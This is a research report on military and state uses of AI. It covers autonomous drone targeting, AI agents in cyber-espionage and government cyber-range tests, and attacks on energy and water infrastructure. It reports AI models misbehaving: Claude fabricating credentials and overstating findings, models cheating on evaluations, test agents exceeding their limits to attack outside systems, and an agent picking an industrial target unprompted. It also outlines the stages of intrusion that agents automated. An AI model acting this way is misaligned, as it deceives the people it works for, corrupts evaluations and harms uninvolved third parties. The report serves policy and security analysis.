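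The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none transmitted a radio signal. This makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but it does not show that the drones chose their targets, because they could have followed routes set before launch. Antena 3 reports the argument that a drone on a preset route would not need an Nvidia chip. However, matching terrain to stored images also takes computing power, and Ukrainian investigators found terrain images in the module. The chip is therefore as consistent with a drone that only navigated by camera as with one that selected a tank.

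The code is better evidence. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say its software showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If so, the software did more than navigate. However, no independent laboratory is known to have examined the code, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian autonomous weapons. The two wrecks that reporters saw came from other drones, so there is also only Ukraine's word that the drone that killed three people carried the same system.

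Bondar, whose 2025 study found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with them. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, she believes that, if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Russia is probably testing drones that select targets, but it is somewhat less certain that one caused these deaths.

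Even if Ukraine's account is entirely right, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and that decision put civilians in danger. The software chose which point in the station to hit. A pilot aiming at the same tanks could also have killed the three people, but might have seen Bubynets running and turned away.

### Does jamming make full autonomy necessary?

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that jamming cuts the links between drones and their pilots, and that both armies hunt drone pilots. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and one person could direct many more drones if each drone needed less human control. Fedorov has compared autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons, arguing that countries that have them will be safe.

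Jamming is a good reason to use terminal guidance, but a much weaker reason to let the drone choose its own target. If the pilot can see the target before the link fails, the drone only needs to follow the object the pilot marked. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The case for full autonomy is strongest for long flights against moving vehicles, where the link may fail before the pilot can mark a target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* accepts that a drone may search by itself once an operator has guided it to the area, but warns that an error on a 200 km flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

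Mistaken identity is also more likely further from the front, where more of the traffic is civilian. In a hypothetical example, a model recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for them. On a road near the front where 20 of every 100 vehicles are military, it would flag 18 military trucks and four civilian lorries, a precision of 82%. Far to the rear, where only two in 100 are military, it would flag about two military trucks and five civilian lorries, and precision would fall to 27% even though the model's error rates had not changed. A test near the front would be a poor guide to how safe the model is 200 km away.

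The enemy can also try to fool the recognition software. The Defence Ministry says its software tells decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface and heat, and CSIS reports that such software can recognise targets despite camouflage that deceives people. Neither gives an error rate. Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the models, and people in Zaporizhzhia hang tarpaulins over gas tanks for the same reason, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. It is not known whether either method works.

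Advocates reply that an imperfect camera is better than none, since an artillery shell cannot recognise anything before it lands. Antena 3 reports that some experts would require AI in future weapons for this reason. The argument holds if the autonomous drone replaces a shell, but replacing a remotely piloted drone removes a person who could have noticed a child. The Red Cross and human rights groups want a person to take part in every decision to strike.

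Surrender is particularly hard for a target-recognition model to detect. The law forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered, but he wears the same uniform as he did a minute earlier, when he was a lawful target. A model trained to find infantry would also have to recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle, possibly in smoke or from behind. No army seems to have published a test of this. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered during a Ukrainian attack that used only drones and ground robots. In a similar unmanned attack in December 2024, people controlled the ground robots remotely, so somebody could watch for a surrender and hold fire.

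## AI agents in network intrusion: a spying campaign and government tests

State hackers automated parts of their work long before machine learning. Their scripts scan networks, guess passwords and copy files, while a person reads the results and chooses the next move. AI agents can now make some of those choices. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which disclosed a spying campaign in November 2025, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks.

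### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002.

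The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven.

They ran several copies of Claude at once and connected them to security-testing tools that anyone can download. The table compares Anthropic's account with Lockheed Martin's seven-step cyber kill chain. It adds the choice of targets and the spread from one machine to others, which the chain does not list as separate steps.

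| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Named each organisation |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several organisations at once | Started the work |
| Preparation, delivery and exploitation | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move to an active attack |
| Installation and remote control | Set up lasting access | Probably passed the access to other teams later |
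| Spread | Collected credentials, such as passwords, and worked out what they opened | Approved their use and any access to especially sensitive systems |
| Action on the objective | Copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied the other 10 to 20% of the effort, but it doesn't explain what it counted. Two examples in its account allow a rough check based on time. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. In these examples, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time. These figures leave out the time they spent choosing targets and building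 their system.

Anthropic also argues that the pace proves Claude was working autonomously. Fortune (2025) quotes its statement that the AI made thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". Nobody could have typed each request at that speed, but an ordinary scanning script can work just as fast without making any decisions. The amount of data involved is better evidence. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material itself instead of advising an operator.

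People decided whether to launch an active attack, whether Claude could use stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and which data to keep. Between those decisions, Claude acted without approval. The check before an attack may have been loose, since in Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude appears to have tested its code against the target before the operator gave approval.

### Claude's false reports of success

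Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. According to Anthropic, the hackers had to check every claimed result carefully, which remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Their reviews lasted two to ten minutes, which seems too short for such careful checking, so they may have done much of it outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

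Some of these errors do a hacker little harm. A false password, for example, fails at the first login. Errors are harder to notice on a list of people to bomb, where a false entry may go undetected even after the strike. Errors about what a stolen document means are also harder to catch. If an intelligence agency let a model sort the files it had stolen, the agency could pass an invented finding to its government, which might act on it.

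### China's denial and the missing evidence

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. But The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that the company did not disclose how it identified the hackers or name any of the 30 targets. On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report. He criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking.

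Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Reports of this kind usually include them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission and that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the disclosure "a marketing stunt". The group's reliance on common tools may have left few distinctive traces, but the addresses it attacked from would still have helped defenders.

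Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argues that the story advertised the power of the company's models. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models. The disclosure was also flawed as advertising, because it revealed that spies had used Claude to enter several organisations before Anthropic stopped them.

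Some independent evidence supports the general claim. According to The Stack, the security company Volexity reported in October 2025 that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models, and Volexity did publish technical indicators. Volexity based its conclusion on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on "nonsensical decisions" that a person would be unlikely to make. This makes it more plausible that such groups use AI, but it doesn't support the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002.

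Anthropic is in a good position to know what Claude did, because the requests went through its own service, but it knows much less about what the hackers did outside Claude. Its records would not show hours they spent writing their own software, testing passwords by hand or reading stolen files, so the human share of the work may have been larger than 10 to 20%. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said in The Star that the campaign showed hackers could hand large parts of their work to AI, but that "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

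TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Only Anthropic's records could show what this group got out of Claude, but researchers can test separately whether models are capable of such work.

### How the British cyber ranges work

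AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

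AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the corporate network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered two models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

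| Published | Model | Corporate network (32 steps) | Industrial plant (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average, never finished | No figure published |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Did not finish |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 | Finished 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
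| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | No separate figure |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No separate figure |

AISI does not seem to have published results on these two ranges for any later model. In a July assessment, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, another downloadable model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

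Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the rise from three completions to six reflects a real improvement. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same success rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The industrial range is clearer evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before.

Even a real doubling might reflect a small change in the model. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 96.3% of steps would then finish three times in ten, and one that succeeds at 98.4% would finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they show how slight improvement at each step can make completions of a long attack go from rare to common within a few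 months.

The first version got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the plant's controls, so its failure on the industrial range is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version got through both the office computers and the controls, but this was a seven-step simulation, and real attacks on power and water systems depend on knowing the particular installation being attacked.

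Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating point to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests although its launch caused less alarm. In AISI's test on the corporate network, GPT-5.5 finished as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. This suggests that Anthropic's model was less exceptional than its launch implied, but it means that two companies had models that could complete a long intrusion.

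### How fast the models are improving

AISI also runs many shorter tests, each covering a single skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. No model could complete the expert-level tests before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

To measure the pace of progress, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert and then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Over a year, time horizons would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

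The faster estimate does not depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Anthropic said in November 2025 that its own evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI says it can't tell yet whether they began a faster trend or were a one-off jump. This is partly because its tests include few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show how much harder a task it could manage. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

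AISI's tests also understate what the models can do, because AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text) to compare old and new models fairly. It allows 100 million tokens on the ranges and expects that models would get further with more. A state could afford many more tokens for a target it cared about.

### What the ranges leave out

These simulated networks have no security staff and lack many of the defensive tools that real networks use, and setting off alarms does not lower a model's score. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

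Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on a more realistic set of ranges, describes them as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The agents broke into real web software and got past some defences on individual machines. But they left warning signs when defences were present, struggled with long sequences of steps after the break-in, and performed much better in some runs than in others.

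The Decoder reports that all five models AISI examined tried to cheat in its cyber tests, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who counts a forbidden shortcut as a solution will overrate the model. These rates come from tasks that require finding a hidden string of text, so they may not apply to the two cyber ranges.

AISI says it is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. Results from those ranges would be much better evidence of what a model could do to a ministry or an arms manufacturer.

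### Comparing the campaign with the tests

GTG-1002 attacked real organisations, which presumably had some security staff and alarms, and several of the attacks worked. Tests on the ranges can't show whether an attack would succeed against real organisations. But outsiders don't know how well the victims were defended, how many attempts each intrusion took, or how many of the networks the hackers could have entered without Claude. Researchers also can't repeat the campaign.

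AISI knows exactly which weaknesses its test networks contain and gives every model the same task repeatedly, so it can compare models and track their progress. It can't measure how much an agent helps a skilled team of hackers, because its models work alone. To find out, researchers could have similar teams attack the same defended test network, some with an agent and some without. No government seems to have published such a trial.

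The success rates on the range (six completions in ten) and in the spying campaign (a handful of intrusions in 30 targets) don't show that agents do worse in the real world. The hackers used older models, and some of their targets may have had no weakness that Claude could find, whereas AISI deliberately built weaknesses into its network.

AISI can also restart the range after a failed attempt, whereas a hacker who fails inside a real network may alert its defenders, who can then close the weakness and look for other intruders. An intelligence agency that would welcome secrets from any of 30 companies can accept many such failures, but a state that wants to pre-position itself in one particular electricity company's network has much more to lose if defenders notice it. The case that agents already help states is therefore stronger for broad spying than for quiet access to one chosen target.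 People can still do the work that requires stealth themselves, and Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions.

### Models that no company can switch off

Anthropic could ban GTG-1002 because Claude runs on a service that the company controls. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer, where the developer cannot see what it is doing or stop it.

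In July 2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new models are also cheap enough that attackers can afford many failed runs. A full run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

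*Sovereign by necessity?* goes further and states that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a few closed models. AISI's July results alone do not support this claim, because AISI did not report that either open model completed the corporate network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

The shrinking lag may help answer one objection to Anthropic's story. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked in The Stack why Chinese hackers would have to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. One possible reason is that the open models available in 2025, including Chinese ones, were considerably worse at this kind of work. As open models catch up, hackers have less reason to use a company's service and risk being watched. The public might then learn less about how states use AI agents even as states use them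 more, since no company would hold the records.

### What researchers expected in 2020

In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) examined where machine learning would help in the cyber kill chain. They thought the technology was overhyped but still important, and expected it to help soon with deceptive emails and with finding weaknesses in software. They thought most attackers would see little need for it because ordinary automation already worked well, and they did not expect it to change the kill chain fundamentally in the near to medium term.

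They were right that new methods would depend on old tools. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security software, and the code it wrote itself mostly connected Claude to that software. They also anticipated that machine learning would require less expertise once someone packaged it in an easy-to-use form. A commercial coding agent is such a package, so the hackers did not have to train their own model.

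Their argument about data has held up less well. They reasoned that an attacker would need plenty of data about a network to train a useful model, but would have to break into the network to get it, and by then might not need the model. This was a sensible objection to the narrow models of the time, but a large language model already has general knowledge of software and can interpret an unfamiliar network as it explores it, so the attacker doesn't need to train it on the target first. Buchanan and colleagues discussed GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, mainly as a tool for writing deceptive emails.

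Buchanan and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might one day produce programs that could move through a network with the kind of improvised reasoning that then required a person at the keyboard. They were partly right. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason, and AISI measures its faster trend from the arrival of such models in late 2024. But the resulting agents are general-purpose models with tools, whereas much of the research that Buchanan and colleagues described trained specialised programs to attack simulated networks.

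One of their examples shows how much may have changed. In 2012, US investigators found that Chinese hackers had reached files on the C-17, an American military cargo aircraft. The hackers didn't know which files mattered, so they sent lists of thousands of file names to Su Bin, a Chinese aviation expert living in Canada, who marked the ones worth stealing. In 2025, by Anthropic's account, its model Claude read stolen data and sorted it by intelligence value within hours. An agency that trusted the results would no longer need an expert on every subject to pick out the valuable files, though it would still need one to check whether the model had sorted them correctly.

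### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing went beyond the limits of their tests and attacked outside systems. AISI's tests resulted in 19 such attacks on real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

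A state that sends an agent into a foreign network takes a similar risk. Operators who approve only the main stages of an attack, as GTG-1002's did, might not notice that the agent had moved on to a hospital or another country's ministry. The victim would see an intrusion from a hostile state and have no reliable way to tell that nobody had ordered it.

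## Sabotage of power and water systems

Sabotaging a plant takes more work than stealing files, because the attacker must also prepare an attack on that particular plant and get past the safety devices that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Three older attacks give an idea of how much work this takes, though nobody has shown that machine learning played a part in any of them.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts

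Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, broke about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. A centrifuge can break if it spins at the wrong speed, so Stuxnet altered the speed for short periods while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Its developers had to know what speeds the rotors could withstand and what the operators expected to see. They reportedly tested the program on similar centrifuges first.

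In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside three Ukrainian electricity distributors took over the operators' control software and opened circuit breakers. About 250,000 people lost power, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, some for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

A year later, the hackers struck a transmission substation near Kyiv with a program that could send commands directly to grid equipment. This power cut lasted about an hour. In 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective devices, so that restoring the power might damage equipment. That attempt failed because of mistakes in their code. The Slovak security company ESET attributes both attacks to Sandworm,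 a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

The Ukrainian hackers' experience suggests that interrupting a supply is much easier than breaking the equipment behind it. Anyone who can use an operator's controls can open a breaker, but staff can close it again the same day. To cause lasting damage, an attacker must defeat protection that engineers designed to work even when operators make mistakes.

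### The attacks on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. The team later found that the hackers had also hit a second, smaller heat plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

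The hackers damaged the controllers in the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Dragos as saying that some key equipment was beyond repair. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The hackers' access also put generation at risk, but CERT Polska says that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

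At the large heat plant, the hackers tried to destroy data on the company's computers with a wiper, a program that overwrites and deletes files. Security software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. The hackers modified the wiper and tried again the same day. ESET, which made the security software, counted three versions and believes all three probably failed. ESET has an interest in saying so, but CERT Polska also reports that the software blocked the attack.

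The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was the only energy site where the hackers are known to have stopped a physical process. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the hackers reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile-data network that both sites used. They spent a week exploring the plant's systems. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, they shut down a steam turbine and the equipment that treats water for the plant's own use, and locked staff out of the controllers. Staff began restoring the systems half an hour later, while the hackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

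The staff did not realise they had been attacked. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed the stoppage on a contractor's engineers and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day, and took more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in.

Officials disagree about how close the attack on Poland's power grid came to causing a blackout. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack "could have caused 500,000 citizens to lose electricity". A senior Polish minister said it came "very close", according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. But Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, as Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* reports.

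CERT Polska's findings support Tusk on the national grid. The figure of 500,000 is close to the number of people who get heat from the larger plant, so the British statement may have described a threat to their heating as a threat to their electricity. Even the threat to heating is uncertain, because ESET found nothing in the wiper that could operate industrial equipment, although the hackers may have had other tools. Homes could still have lost heat if the boilers relied enough on the computers under attack, but how much they did is not public.

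### The code that a language model probably wrote

The hackers used two wipers. CERT Polska calls the one from the energy sites DynoWiper and does not suggest that AI wrote it. The second, LazyWiper, appeared only at the manufacturing company. That company had no connection to the energy sites, and the hackers apparently attacked it opportunistically.

CERT Polska concluded that a large language model "likely" generated LazyWiper. It based this on the part of the script that overwrites files, which differs in style and layout from the rest and contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The report says in one passage that a model probably wrote this part, and in another that a model probably wrote most of the script. The evidence better supports the narrower claim, because a change of style partway through suggests that the two parts had different authors.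 A person could have written the rest, or taken it from another model or an older script.

The generated code was not especially good. It overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was slower than overwriting the whole file. A hacker who could not write such code would still have gained something from the model. But these hackers had another wiper that they, or somebody working with them, had written without any known help from AI.

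CERT Polska also found signs of automation at the energy sites. At the wind and solar farms, for example, the attack went through the devices in numerical order and, if it failed on one, skipped the rest of that section. An ordinary script behaves like this. An AI agent would probably have tried another approach or moved on to the next device, so the pattern is slight evidence against the use of an agent.

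### Which Russian service did it

ESET attributed the DynoWiper attack to Sandworm, a GRU hacking group, with medium confidence. The wiper resembled one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, the hackers spread it through the network as Sandworm usually does, and ESET knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers in the European Union. Dragos also blamed a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

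CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the hackers had worked through largely matched those of a different group, known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. That group had long been interested in energy companies but was not publicly known to have destroyed anything. CERT Polska thought DynoWiper's likeness to Sandworm's earlier wipers was too weak to show who wrote it. In July 2026 Britain and the EU attributed the attack to Centre 16, the unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, that runs Static Tundra. Poland's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU's position.

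The British announcement gives no new technical evidence, though the governments may have intelligence they cannot publish. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, records both attributions. Both could be partly right, because ESET assessed only the wiper and says that another group may have obtained the access and handed it over, as one did for Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025. Russia denies carrying out such attacks, and in June President Vladimir Putin called European allegations of sabotage baseless.

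Analysts could not use LazyWiper to settle the matter because it had no distinctive features. They often identify hackers by their programming habits, but they lose some of those clues when a model writes the code.

The attribution to the FSB does not formally cover the smaller heat plant. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that CERT Polska did not say who carried out that attack. The same hackers were probably responsible, since the attackers entered through a wind farm and disabled some of the equipment in the same way as at the other sites.

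### The power cut in Caracas

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, while US forces were capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights were "largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command contributed to the raid. According to SecurityWeek, unnamed officials then told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air-defence radars. *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (Axios, 2026) cites former officials who gave a similar account. Fortune (2026) stated as fact that the blackout did not result from bombed towers or severed lines.

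CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage at three or more substations, including burning equipment and large-calibre bullet holes. Grid and military experts who saw the footage said this damage alone could explain the power cuts. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that a cyberattack caused them.

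CyberScoop also argues that the length of the power cuts, a couple of hours, suggests physical damage, because power should return within minutes after a pure cyberattack. This argument is weak, since the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine left some people without power for much longer. The bullet holes are better evidence, but hackers could still have switched off some equipment before the shooting started.

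Hackers may also have helped without switching anything off. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, says that Cyber Command could have gathered intelligence on the grid, disrupted it, or both. It adds that bombing is more reliable once a military operation has begun. Planners could have used months of access to the grid's computers to choose which substations to attack, and the damage would then look like the result of gunfire alone.

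Neither CyberScoop nor RUSI describes any use of AI in the cyber operation, and no official seems to have claimed any. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that US forces had used Claude in the raid, but did not say what for. We therefore have no basis for linking an AI model to the power cut.

### The water utility in Monterrey

The best evidence of AI helping hackers approach a control system comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown hacker or group broke into several government organisations there. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to examine the part about the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them hacking tools that AI had written.

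The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude found a server that links the office network to the industrial systems. Nobody had told it to look for one, but it identified the server's purpose and rated it an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a large number of passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the systems that control the water.

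Every attempt to get into those systems failed, so Dragos's claim that Claude helped to develop "a viable access pathway" to them is overstated. The more important finding is that the intruder showed no knowledge of industrial systems and no prior interest in them. Without Claude, they might have stolen the utility's files and overlooked the server.

The intruder stopped at the login page, so we can't tell from this case whether Claude could have done any harm past it. To contaminate or cut off a city's water, Claude would have had to learn how the pumps, valves and chemical dosing worked together, and how alarms or staff would respond.

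The table compares the cases by how far the hackers got.

| Case | Stage reached | Physical effect | Documented role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Changed how machines ran and hid it from operators | About 1,000 centrifuges broken | None |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Opened breakers | Power cuts of up to six hours | None |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Opened breakers, but failed to disable protection | Power cut of about an hour | None |
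| Polish wind and solar farms | Damaged site controllers | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | None |
| Larger Polish heat plant | Started a wiper, which security software blocked | None | None |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | Shut down industrial controllers | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | None |
| Polish manufacturer | Ran a wiper on company computers | None reported | A model probably wrote some or most of the wiper |
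| Caracas | Unknown | Power cuts, which physical attacks could explain | None |
| Monterrey | Tried to log in to a server linked to industrial systems | None | Claude wrote tools, chose the server and tried passwords |

AI had a documented role in only two of these cases, and neither had a known physical effect. Hackers may have used AI in the other cases without investigators finding out. Investigators normally see only what hackers leave in the victim's network, and in Poland the hackers erased many of the logs. If they had used a model to plan their attack or to read stolen documents, CERT Polska would probably have found no trace of it. Much more is known about Monterrey because Gambit obtained the intruder's own files.

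### Volt Typhoon and hidden access

The best-known case of pre-positioning, or keeping hidden access for later disruption, involves Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft exposed in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war with the United States. China denies this and has described Volt Typhoon as a criminal ransomware group.

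The agencies based their conclusion partly on the choice of victims, since a small utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign government. One victim was the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos found that the hackers had been inside its network for more than 300 days and had taken data on the layout and operation of the local grid. That data would be useful to a saboteur, but also to an air force choosing which substations to bomb or an analyst estimating how much electricity a military base uses.

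Defenders cannot tell a spy from a saboteur by watching the intruder, because both map the network, steal passwords and read technical documents. They differ in what they do at the end. Saboteurs also have to prepare an attack on particular equipment, but they can do much of that outside the victim's network. In Poland, hackers loaded altered software onto controllers, and some of it was a version that none of the affected farms had installed, so the hackers had probably obtained it elsewhere.

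In Poland, some such intrusions have been followed by destructive malware and others have not. At the larger heat plant, an intruder began exploring the network and stealing passwords in March 2025, with a particular interest in the industrial systems. This could have been taken for spying until the wiper appeared in December. CERT Polska suspects that the same group was active throughout, but could not fully confirm it. ESET reports that Sandworm had spied on Polish energy companies for years without destroying anything.

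Intruders may not know whether their access will be used for spying or sabotage, because a government can gain access to a network for intelligence and decide years later to use it for sabotage. RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence before the raid, but says outsiders do not know whether it then used that access to disrupt anything.

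Whether an intruder is spying or preparing for war makes little practical difference to the utility, which has to remove the intruder either way. It matters more to governments, because states generally tolerate espionage. A government that treats every intrusion as preparation for war may start a confrontation over ordinary spying, but if it assumes the intruders are only spying, it may lose its power grid on the first day of a war.

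### What AI would change

AI could enable more people to attack a control system, speed up their work, or add to their knowledge of industrial processes. The evidence is most direct for speed. Dragos says that Claude recognised the important server in Monterrey within hours of getting into the network, and that it did days or weeks of work on hacking tools in hours. The comparison with human speed is an expert estimate, because nobody timed a human team on the same task.

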